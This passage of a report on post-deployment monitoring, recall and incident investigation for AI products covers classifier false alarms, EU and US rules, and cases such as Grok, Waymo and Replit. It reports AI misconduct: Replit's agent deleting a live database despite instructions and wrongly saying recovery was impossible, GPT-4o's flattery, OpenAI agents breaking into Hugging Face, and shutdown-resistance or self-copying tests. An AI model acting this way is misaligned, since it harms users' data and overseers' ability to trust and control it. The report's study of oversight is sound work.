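Reviewers who read a sample of conversations can notice problems that nobody thought to define. But a random sample, like a test before release, will usually miss a rare problem. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding one by including more conversations that are long or that users rated badly. They then have to correct for this choice when they estimate how common a problem is.

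Outside researchers took about three years to publish the error rates of the first Epic sepsis model, whereas Kevin Roose's column about the Bing chatbot appeared nine days after Microsoft presented it. A column like his shows that a behaviour occurs but gives little idea of how often.

Regulators often act only after someone else has noticed a problem, but they can demand evidence that others cannot get. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of companies that develop the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can also order some companies to keep data and explain their systems. Public incident databases collect reports from several of these channels.

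### The false-alarm problem

When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, 100 million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier correctly flags 990 of those and wrongly flags about a million others, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

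The company can raise the classifier's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more harmful conversations. Improving precision (the share of alarms that are correct) usually worsens recall (the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches), and vice versa.

A second stage of review helps a lot. Suppose a larger, slower model rereads every flagged conversation in full, keeping 95% of the true alarms and dismissing 99% of the false ones. People then read the remaining conversations, keeping 90% of the true alarms still there and dismissing 98% of the false ones.

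| Stage | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Second model | 940 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Human reviewers | 846 | 200 | 81% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to read, reading all the alarms from the first classifier would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. Reading only those left by the second model would take about 115 people. But each stage loses some true alarms, so the whole process catches 85% of harmful conversations instead of 99%.

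These figures assume that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the first classifier wrongly flags a novelist's suicide scene, a similar model may well flag it too. If the second model dismissed only 80% of the false alarms, 200,000 would remain.

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm. OpenAI automatically sends the parts of a ChatGPT conversation that show signs of acute distress to models it considers better at handling them. Switching models by mistake does the user very little harm, so the company can act at once on a weak signal, but it would be reckless to suspend an account or call the police on the same signal.

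It is also hard to check whether a classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations. In this example, it misses ten, which are among the 99 million conversations it does not flag. Even if it missed half of the harmful conversations, only about one in 200,000 unflagged conversations would be harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 of them would probably include none. Companies therefore tend to estimate the share caught using test cases, which may be easier to recognise than real ones.

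Small errors matter even more when a company wants to measure how common a harm is. It can estimate this by subtracting the false alarms it expects from the total number of alarms. But if it believes its classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations when the true figure is 1.01%, it will conclude that about 11 conversations in 100,000 are harmful when only one is.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

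In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used a detection system to estimate how often those signs appear in real conversations.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
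|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder calculated the numbers of people by multiplying OpenAI's percentages by roughly 800 million weekly users. For suicide, the percentage of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the percentage of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

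These figures describe the condition of people who use ChatGPT but do not show that ChatGPT caused it. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill or suicidal, and US government surveys find that about 5% of adults seriously consider suicide in a given year. Some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. To learn whether the product makes people worse, researchers would have to follow similar people who used it differently, or compare groups the company had randomly assigned to different versions. OpenAI says a California court has combined lawsuits about particular cases involving ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding.

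The estimates themselves are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that they may change significantly, and compares detection to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't publish the system's precision or recall. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would account for about 70% of the psychosis and mania figure. If it missed many cases, the true figure could be higher.

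Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. Clinicians who rated the models' replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. This disagreement concerns the quality of replies rather than the number of people in distress, but it limits how accurately anyone can measure the models' behaviour.

News reports introduced further errors. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeats Wired's figure that 2.4 million people a week may be expressing suicidal thoughts or putting the chatbot before real life. That figure adds two groups of 1.2 million, but OpenAI says its categories overlap, so the true total is lower. A German news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, gives 0.15% as a share of conversations when it is a share of users.

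heise makes a fair criticism of how OpenAI presented its progress, which is that the company compared the new model with different predecessors in different tests. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm than from GPT-4o. In an automated test on the same subjects, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. A reader can't easily tell from this how the previous GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o.

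OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real use had fallen by 65–80%, depending on the subject, but left out the rates themselves. A 65% fall could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The actual rates would be more useful for judging the product than the number of users in distress, because the company controls its replies but not its users' health.

Still, OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that outsiders could not have calculated and that were bound to produce alarming headlines. It doesn't appear to have published newer percentages, and it has warned that later ones may not be comparable because its definitions and methods keep changing.

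### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best-documented evidence about AI products after release comes from American medicine. Nobody has a count of most kinds of AI product, but the FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls, so researchers can count both the products and the failures.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the two lists in November 2024. Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall. These 60 devices had 182 recall events, because some had several recalls and the researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

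Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of authorisation. According to Lee and colleagues, this is about twice the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. But many of the AI devices were new, and a device on sale for only a year can't have a recall in its third year, so the 43% figure overstates the share of recalls that happen early.

The researchers accounted for this with a survival analysis that followed each device only for as long as it had been available. They estimated that 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined, so the risk in the first year is about twice the yearly risk in the next two. This still supports watching a new device most closely at the start.

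Nearly all the devices had entered the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective test on patients. According to MedTech Dive, Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. Many devices without recalls had not undergone them either, so this alone is weak evidence that the lack of trials led to the recalls.

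The comparison between devices is more informative. After adjusting for company type, authorisation year and medical specialty, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Validation here means any reported test on clinical data, including old records.

The study can't show that the missing tests caused the recalls. Makers who skip validation may also be careless in other ways, or may make different kinds of device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units and employ more people to look for faults.

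That suggests a general problem with judging products by recalls. A device with no recalls may be safe, or its maker may not be watching it. The study also left out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so some companies may have corrected faults without adding to the count. A company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, so a recall does not imply an injury.

### What European law requires

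Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Besides recruitment and exam marking, high-risk uses include credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A law firm's annotated copy, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current text. The main duties are to:

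- set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks
- "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime
- use this data to check that the product still meets the Act's requirements
- study its interaction with other AI systems, where relevant
- base all this on a written plan, which forms part of the product's technical documentation

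The data can come from the organisations that use the product, such as hospitals and employers, which often see errors that the maker can't. It can also come from other sources. Police forces and other law-enforcement bodies do not have to share sensitive operational data.

Article 72 doesn't set a sample size, a schedule or an acceptable error rate, so a lot depends on the quality of the plan. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The official reasoning, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that makers need flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation. Flexibility is reasonable for products that differ so much, but it will make a weak plan harder to challenge.

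The amendment postponed most high-risk duties but kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, and Article 72 falls under that date. However, it also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. According to a Council of the EU working paper on the draft amendment, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. On this reading, Article 72 is in force but does not yet cover any product.

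Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology laws, instead lists the duty as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026 (*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Council paper's argument seems stronger, because Article 72 depends on a category that is not yet in effect. In practice, monitoring becomes compulsory in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products.

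Even then, the Act will not cover many existing products. It covers a high-risk system already on sale before those dates only if its maker later changes the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A maker could therefore keep selling a fixed formula, like the one in the first sepsis model, without ever having to monitor it under Article 72. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, so the article would not normally require the kind of measurement that OpenAI published.

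### NIST's report on monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of research. According to Airia's *NIST AI 800-4* (2026), the workshops involved more than 200 experts and the review covered 87 papers.

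The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. In the case of a hiring tool, for example, a company might ask:

- whether its rankings are still accurate
- whether the service is running
- whether recruiters rely on it too heavily
- whether applicants can manipulate it
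- whether it obeys employment law
- what happens to the job market if most employers use it

A company that does only the first two may believe it is monitoring its product, because ordinary software firms have long measured such things.

Several obstacles in NIST's report help to explain the cases above. The consultancy iason's summary mentions the difficulty of detecting model drift, getting reliable evidence about what the right answer was, and combining records scattered across systems. It also mentions cost, a shortage of experts and poor incentives. The sepsis model shows why reliable evidence can be hard to get. A hospital knows a patient's score at once, but it may take days to establish whether the patient had sepsis.

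The report describes the problems more than it offers solutions. Rao and colleagues quote practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods. A company that wants to monitor its product well still has to decide for itself how many conversations to sample and how many false alarms to accept.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If they expect someone to read the conversation, they may stop mentioning the problems that monitoring is meant to find. Stored conversations can also leak, or a court may order a company to hand them over. These are good reasons not to have employees read conversations routinely, but a company can learn a lot without doing so.

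In 2024 Anthropic described a method called Clio, which analyses conversations in aggregate:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few people and checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
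5. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

This can reveal patterns that nobody had defined in advance. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam, which would have been hard to recognise from any one conversation.

A company can protect people further by adding random noise to its counts, a technique called differential privacy. If each person adds at most one to a count, the standard version adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. That much noise barely affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of five meaningless.

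Both techniques protect individuals by hiding small groups, so they can also hide rare harms. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day and the system discards any group of fewer than 1,000 people. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 100 times a day, so it would take at least ten days to reach 1,000 people, and longer if the cases fell into different groups. Aggregate analysis also can't help a particular person in danger, because it is designed not to identify individuals.

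Companies therefore have reason to use both approaches: aggregate analysis to find unfamiliar patterns, and classifiers on individual conversations to detect a few urgent dangers. People then need to read only the few conversations that remain after the second stage. This doesn't fully answer the privacy objection, because a computer still processes every conversation and users have to trust the company's account of who can see the results.

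### Models on users' own machines

When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, its developer normally receives no conversations to classify, sample or summarise, so nobody could calculate figures like OpenAI's for that model. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded the model, but not how many people use it, what they use it for or how they have altered it.

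Complaints, researchers and journalists can still reveal problems. Researchers can run the model as often as they like and examine its parameters, which they usually can't do with ChatGPT. But testing what the model can do doesn't show how it is affecting people. If another company offers the model as an online service, that company can monitor its own users, though it may not share what it finds.

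A maker could ask users to send back reports or samples of conversations, but those who agree will probably differ from those who refuse. Someone using a model to make abusive images, for example, is unlikely to volunteer. The EU's AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk ones. Article 72 will require the maker of a downloadable high-risk system to monitor it, but the maker will depend on the organisations that run the system for most of the data.

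## Stopping the behaviour and withdrawing the product

Once a company knows its product is causing harm, somebody has to stop the behaviour, usually before anyone fully understands the cause. Switching the product off would stop it, but would also take the product away from everyone who was using it safely, and a narrower measure is often enough.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the available measures into five kinds: shutdown, and limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes. The paper is about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but the same measures work against ordinary harms. Rollback, which the paper treats as a fallback, has its own row here because companies use it so often.

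| Measure | Speed | Cost to legitimate users | What the company must have ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Minutes, once it knows whom to block | Little for a block; severe for anyone not on an approved list | Verified accounts and a list of customers who can't do without the product |
| Limit how often people can use it | Minutes | Heavy users and businesses slow down or stop | Adjustable limits for each account |
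| Restrict features | Hours for a switch or filter, weeks for retraining | Anyone who used the feature properly loses it | A separate switch for each feature, and tested filters |
| Restrict uses | Days | Whole trades may lose the product | Knowledge of what customers do with it, and terms that allow the restriction |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Users lose improvements, and some applications break | A stored version that still works, and the computers to run it |
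| Shut down | Minutes to switch off, perhaps months to restore | Everyone loses the product | Substitutes for critical customers, and somebody with authority to decide |

The speeds are approximate and assume good preparation. The order only roughly follows severity, since an approved list that shuts out 99% of users is harsher than turning off one feature.

Limits on how often a product can be used rarely fix the problem, but they can allow time for analysis (Tech Policy Press, 2024). Feature restrictions vary the most. Examples include Microsoft's five-turn cap on Bing chats, filters on dangerous replies and rules that stop an agent from browsing the web. Retraining a model to refuse certain requests is slower and less certain, because it discourages the behaviour without necessarily removing the ability.

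A company can also combine measures. For instance, it might keep the current model running for hospitals that depend on it and move everyone else to an older one.

### What has to be ready

Much of the delay in an emergency comes from working out who has the authority to decide. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model starts giving unrelated answers at one in the morning. An automatic rule cuts off most customers once more than 3% of replies are unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team suspects a hack, but the chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

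In that case the company had agreed beforehand what evidence it would need and who would decide. Toyota went further by letting any worker on its production lines pull a cord to stop work. A company could similarly let its safety testers or customer service staff suspend a single feature, since a mistaken stop would do little harm.

Some failures happen too fast for people to stop them in time. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, cost it $440 million in under an hour. Automatic limits make sense where a fault can do that much damage so quickly, though false alarms will sometimes trigger them.

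A developer whose contracts promise that its service will be available 99.9% of the time also has a reason to bring a dangerous model back early. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, refunds agreed in advance, and backup systems for customers whose work is critical to safety. The backup may be an older model, ordinary software or a person.

The company also needs a rule for restoring the product. Without one, the people who lost revenue during the shutdown will probably decide when it ends. The company could keep the model off until an independent reviewer approves its return.

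In 2024, Tech Policy Press found that the safety policies published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had no detailed plans for incidents after release. The companies have since revised those policies, and they may well have internal plans, but outsiders can't assess plans that aren't published.

### Why companies hesitate

A company that withdraws a product loses revenue and permanently loses some customers to competitors. Withdrawal also damages its reputation and may breach its contracts. If every model of that type carries the same danger, the cautious company suffers these losses while its competitors keep selling theirs.

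A company that expects to pay for only part of the damage from a fault has a reason to delay pausing its product. Suppose a suspected fault, if real, does $100 million of damage a day, and pausing the product would prevent all of it. The pause costs the company $4 million a day and its users another $1 million. Counting everyone's losses, the pause is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5%. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it compares its own $4 million loss with a $10 million share of the damage, and will wait until the chance exceeds 40%.

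That threshold would fall if companies had to pay for more of the harm or if a pause cost them less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model.

Companies also hesitate more to withdraw a product the longer it has been in use. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for writing about science, after three days. Hardly anyone relied on either by then. A model is much harder to withdraw once thousands of businesses have built software on it.

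### Grok's image editing

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. People use it through its own app and website and through X, Musk's social network. In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler on X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users alter any posted picture with Grok, and many used it to undress people in photographs, including children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum, but that figure is extrapolated from about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between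 roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The New York Times, using a different method, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

The company tightened its restrictions in steps, while regulators started to act:

- **Early January 2026:** X's safety account warned that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).
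- **9 January:** X let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account on the network. Other ways of reaching the same tools stayed open to everyone.
- **10–11 January:** Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Both lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards.
- **12 January:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X.
- **14 January:** X said that it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes, for subscribers as well. It also announced blocks on generating such images in places where they are illegal.
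- **26 January:** The European Commission opened its own inquiry under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

X first warned users, although the fault lay in a feature. A warning deters only people who expect to be caught. The subscriber limit meant that fewer people could make these images and that those who did were easier to identify, but the British government objected that it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. If X had switched off the editing of photographs of people on the first day, legitimate users would have lost little. At the campaign group's estimated rate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

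The steps also left gaps, because users can reach the same model through several interfaces. Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the January restrictions and, in the first round, got sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Grok did this even when the user said the person pictured had not consented. Anyone checking such a restriction should test the app, the website, the social network and a paid account separately.

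Official inquiries have been slow. In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) reported that it had finished gathering evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not meet them, it will issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. It could fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The Commission's inquiry was also still open in early December.

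The investigations have led to changes in the products. Ofcom found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, and X fixed this. British users can no longer make or share pornography with Grok's image tools, and Grok's companion characters are not allowed to have sexually explicit conversations, according to Tahabriti's *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent*.

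An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones, and argues that the Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. The new ban won't speed up investigations, but it may make the next case simpler because the tool itself is now forbidden.

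### Waymo's school-bus recall

In American states, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month.

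By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August. The district said that five of them came after Waymo reported updating its software. It asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the beginning and end of the day until the company had solved the problem, but Waymo declined. The district was asking for a restriction on use, of the kind O'Brien and colleagues list, which would have left Waymo's passengers without service for a few hours in a few streets.

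In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already fixed them remotely with a software update, sent to the whole fleet by 17 November. Fixing cars remotely has a great advantage over an ordinary recall, in which owners have to bring their cars to a garage and many never do.

But installing the update everywhere did not stop the behaviour. By late January 2026 the Austin district had counted at least 24 violations, several of them after the recall. The rate had probably fallen, from about six a month in the autumn to two or three, but the later period included school holidays, and nobody has published how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus.

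A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, then looked into individual cases. Its preliminary report describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in January and sent a question to a remote assistant, a human employee, about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Better driving software might not have prevented this, because the mistake came from remote assistance, another part of the product.

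In an ordinary recall, regulators mostly track the share of products the maker has repaired. With software, that share can reach 100% in days, so it is a poor measure of whether the repair worked. It is more useful to measure how often the behaviour occurs after the update, with somebody other than the maker doing the counting if possible, as the Austin district did.

### Replit's deleted database

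The American company Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using it to build an application. He had repeatedly told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

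Rolling back a product changes its future behaviour but doesn't reverse its past actions. Replit could have replaced its agent with the previous month's version in a few hours, but that would not have restored the database the agent had deleted.

Lemkin recovered his data by using Replit's function for restoring an earlier state of a project, despite messages from the agent that recovery was impossible. The recovery depended on a stored copy of the data, not on the version of the model. Because the agent was wrong about recovery, someone handling such a failure should not take its account of the damage as evidence.

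No stored copy would have helped if the agent had emailed the 1,200 executives or paid an invoice. The precautions for an agent therefore have to be in place before it acts:

- backups that the agent cannot reach
- a test copy of the data, separate from the live one
- a requirement that a person confirm deletions, payments and messages to outsiders
- a complete log of the agent's actions, so that people can find and undo what is undoable

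Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both measures are sensible, and ordinary software companies had kept test and live databases separate for decades.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new problems. If it is moving records from one system to another, an abrupt halt may leave some records in both and others in neither. A shutdown plan for agents should specify which tasks to finish and which to abandon.

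### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o's style, and others described its removal as losing a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

OpenAI made a second, more careful attempt to withdraw GPT-4o. At the end of January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its date.

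OpenAI presented this as a change of product, though GPT-4o was also the model whose flattery had caused the trouble of April 2025. Although it was not a recall, it shows what recalling a companion product might do. The people who depend on a chatbot for comfort may be the ones it harms most, and they will also suffer most when it disappears. Their distress does not justify keeping a harmful product, just as withdrawal symptoms do not justify keeping a harmful drug on sale. But doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually, and a company can phase out a chatbot in a similar way.

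A company withdrawing a product can give notice, let people save their conversations, and tell them where to find human help. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice in 2026, which was better than none. But a company can only give notice when the danger develops slowly. If a model has started encouraging people to hurt themselves, the company has to restrict it at once and offer support afterwards.

### Models that nobody can recall

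None of these measures affects copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its numerical parameters), or someone steals them, the developer can't block users it doesn't know about, and those users can remove any filter that comes with the files.

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in a public collection of training data that had been used to make Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. They recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It gave no reason, and other people's copies remained easy to find.

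The developer can still stop distributing the faulty version, warn its users and publish a better one. This works with careful users, such as a business that wants a safe product, but not with someone who prefers the faulty version. Hosting sites can also take down copies, which makes the model harder to find and removes it from casual use.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can do more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI runs on these companies' computers, so the cloud company can often identify who is running a model and turn it off. Authorities already deal with anonymous illegal websites this way. This doesn't work for a small model running on a laptop, because no cloud company is involved.

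Developers cannot recall model weights once they are published, so the decision to publish them deserves more care than the release of an online product. Openness has benefits, such as allowing outside research, but the developer should assume that every version it publishes will remain in use somewhere.

### Existing powers to compel withdrawal

If a company won't act, a government may be able to force it to. In the United States, such powers mostly belong to agencies that regulate particular kinds of product. NHTSA can order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect, and the FDA can order one for a medical device that will probably cause serious harm. Makers usually recall products voluntarily, as Waymo did, partly because they know the agency could compel them.

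Nobody has such clear authority over a general chatbot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of consumer products after a hearing, but whether a model counts as a consumer product is unsettled.

European regulators have broader powers. The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching new customers, from recall, which takes it out of use for existing ones, if necessary by disabling it. National authorities can require either for a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

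For general-purpose models, the power belongs to the European Commission, which can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before asking, the Commission can hold talks in which the developer offers binding commitments. A developer that disregards the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, so it has little experience of using it.

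Governments have also used laws written for other purposes. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In June 2026, the US government issued a directive to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the directive as further evidence that companies and others need a more stable system of regulation.

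### California's emergency shutdown proposal

The report that Newsom released in November 2026 proposes letting California order an immediate halt to a model. According to UA.News, the state could do so if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. CalMatters describes the power as one for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

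An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each order and revise its guidance.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would also have to draw up containment plans with cloud companies, covering how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers would check the plans regularly, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. According to the report, however, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

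*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the new proposal revives elements of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to LegiPlex's summary, that bill would have required developers to have the means for a prompt full shutdown before they began training certain models. The new proposal would also give the state the power to order a shutdown. Newsom's administration has drafted the legislation, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

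A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could hardly afford to refuse. A company that earned $40 billion a year from its system would take in about $110 million a day and might refuse.

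Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

### Error, abuse and dependence

Officials with a shutdown power may stop a safe model on weak evidence, or wait for certainty while a dangerous one keeps running. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that current proposals leave the triggers undefined and rely on shutdown procedures that may be untested. The criticism is fair, because "compelling evidence" of an "imminent" catastrophe could mean a model found copying itself to outside servers or only a worrying test result, and a company can't prepare properly for both. But a list of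 exact triggers would miss behaviour that nobody predicted, which is the kind an emergency power exists for. A law could name some triggers and leave room for judgement, provided that orders based on judgement expire within days unless a court extends them.

A government might also abuse the power to switch off a chatbot, either because it dislikes the chatbot's answers about an election or because it has quarrelled with the developer. Since an order would take effect before a court had heard the company, even an unlawful one could achieve its purpose within a week. California's proposal guards against abuse with judicial review, a duty to use the least restrictive measure and an inquiry after every order. Publishing the evidence as soon as it was safe to do so would also help. Governments can already abuse informal pressure in the same way, with none of these protections.

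Dependence makes both problems worse, because the more people rely on a model, the more harm a mistaken or abusive order does. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023, four months after the product's release, provides some evidence. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also used tools that disguise a user's location, which let them get around the block. A hospital or power company that has since built its work around a model would not recover in two days unless it had a backup.

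This favours the narrow measures in O'Brien and colleagues' list. An official who can order a company to turn off one feature, or to keep a model away from the open internet, can act on weaker evidence than one who can only shut everything down, because a mistaken order does less harm. Narrow measures would also have suited the cases here better. Undressing people in photographs is a grave harm, but it would not meet California's test of a catastrophe, and stopping it called for an order to switch off an editing tool within hours.

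## Investigating and reporting incidents

Switching off a feature can stop the harm without revealing its cause. Until someone finds the cause, the company can't tell whether the behaviour will return when it switches the feature back on, and other companies can't tell whether their products have the same fault.

### Finding the cause

An investigator's first job is to save the evidence. For an AI product, that evidence is the full conversation or list of actions, with timestamps, and everything that shaped the replies: the exact model version, the system prompt, the filters, any stored notes about the user, what the tools returned, and the setting that controls how much the model varies its answers. Many companies delete logs after a few weeks and change system prompts often, so investigators may have little time to collect it all.

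Changing an AI system to stop it from causing harm can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a maker must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A software company can usually stop the harm and keep the evidence by copying the faulty version to an isolated machine before rolling back the public one.

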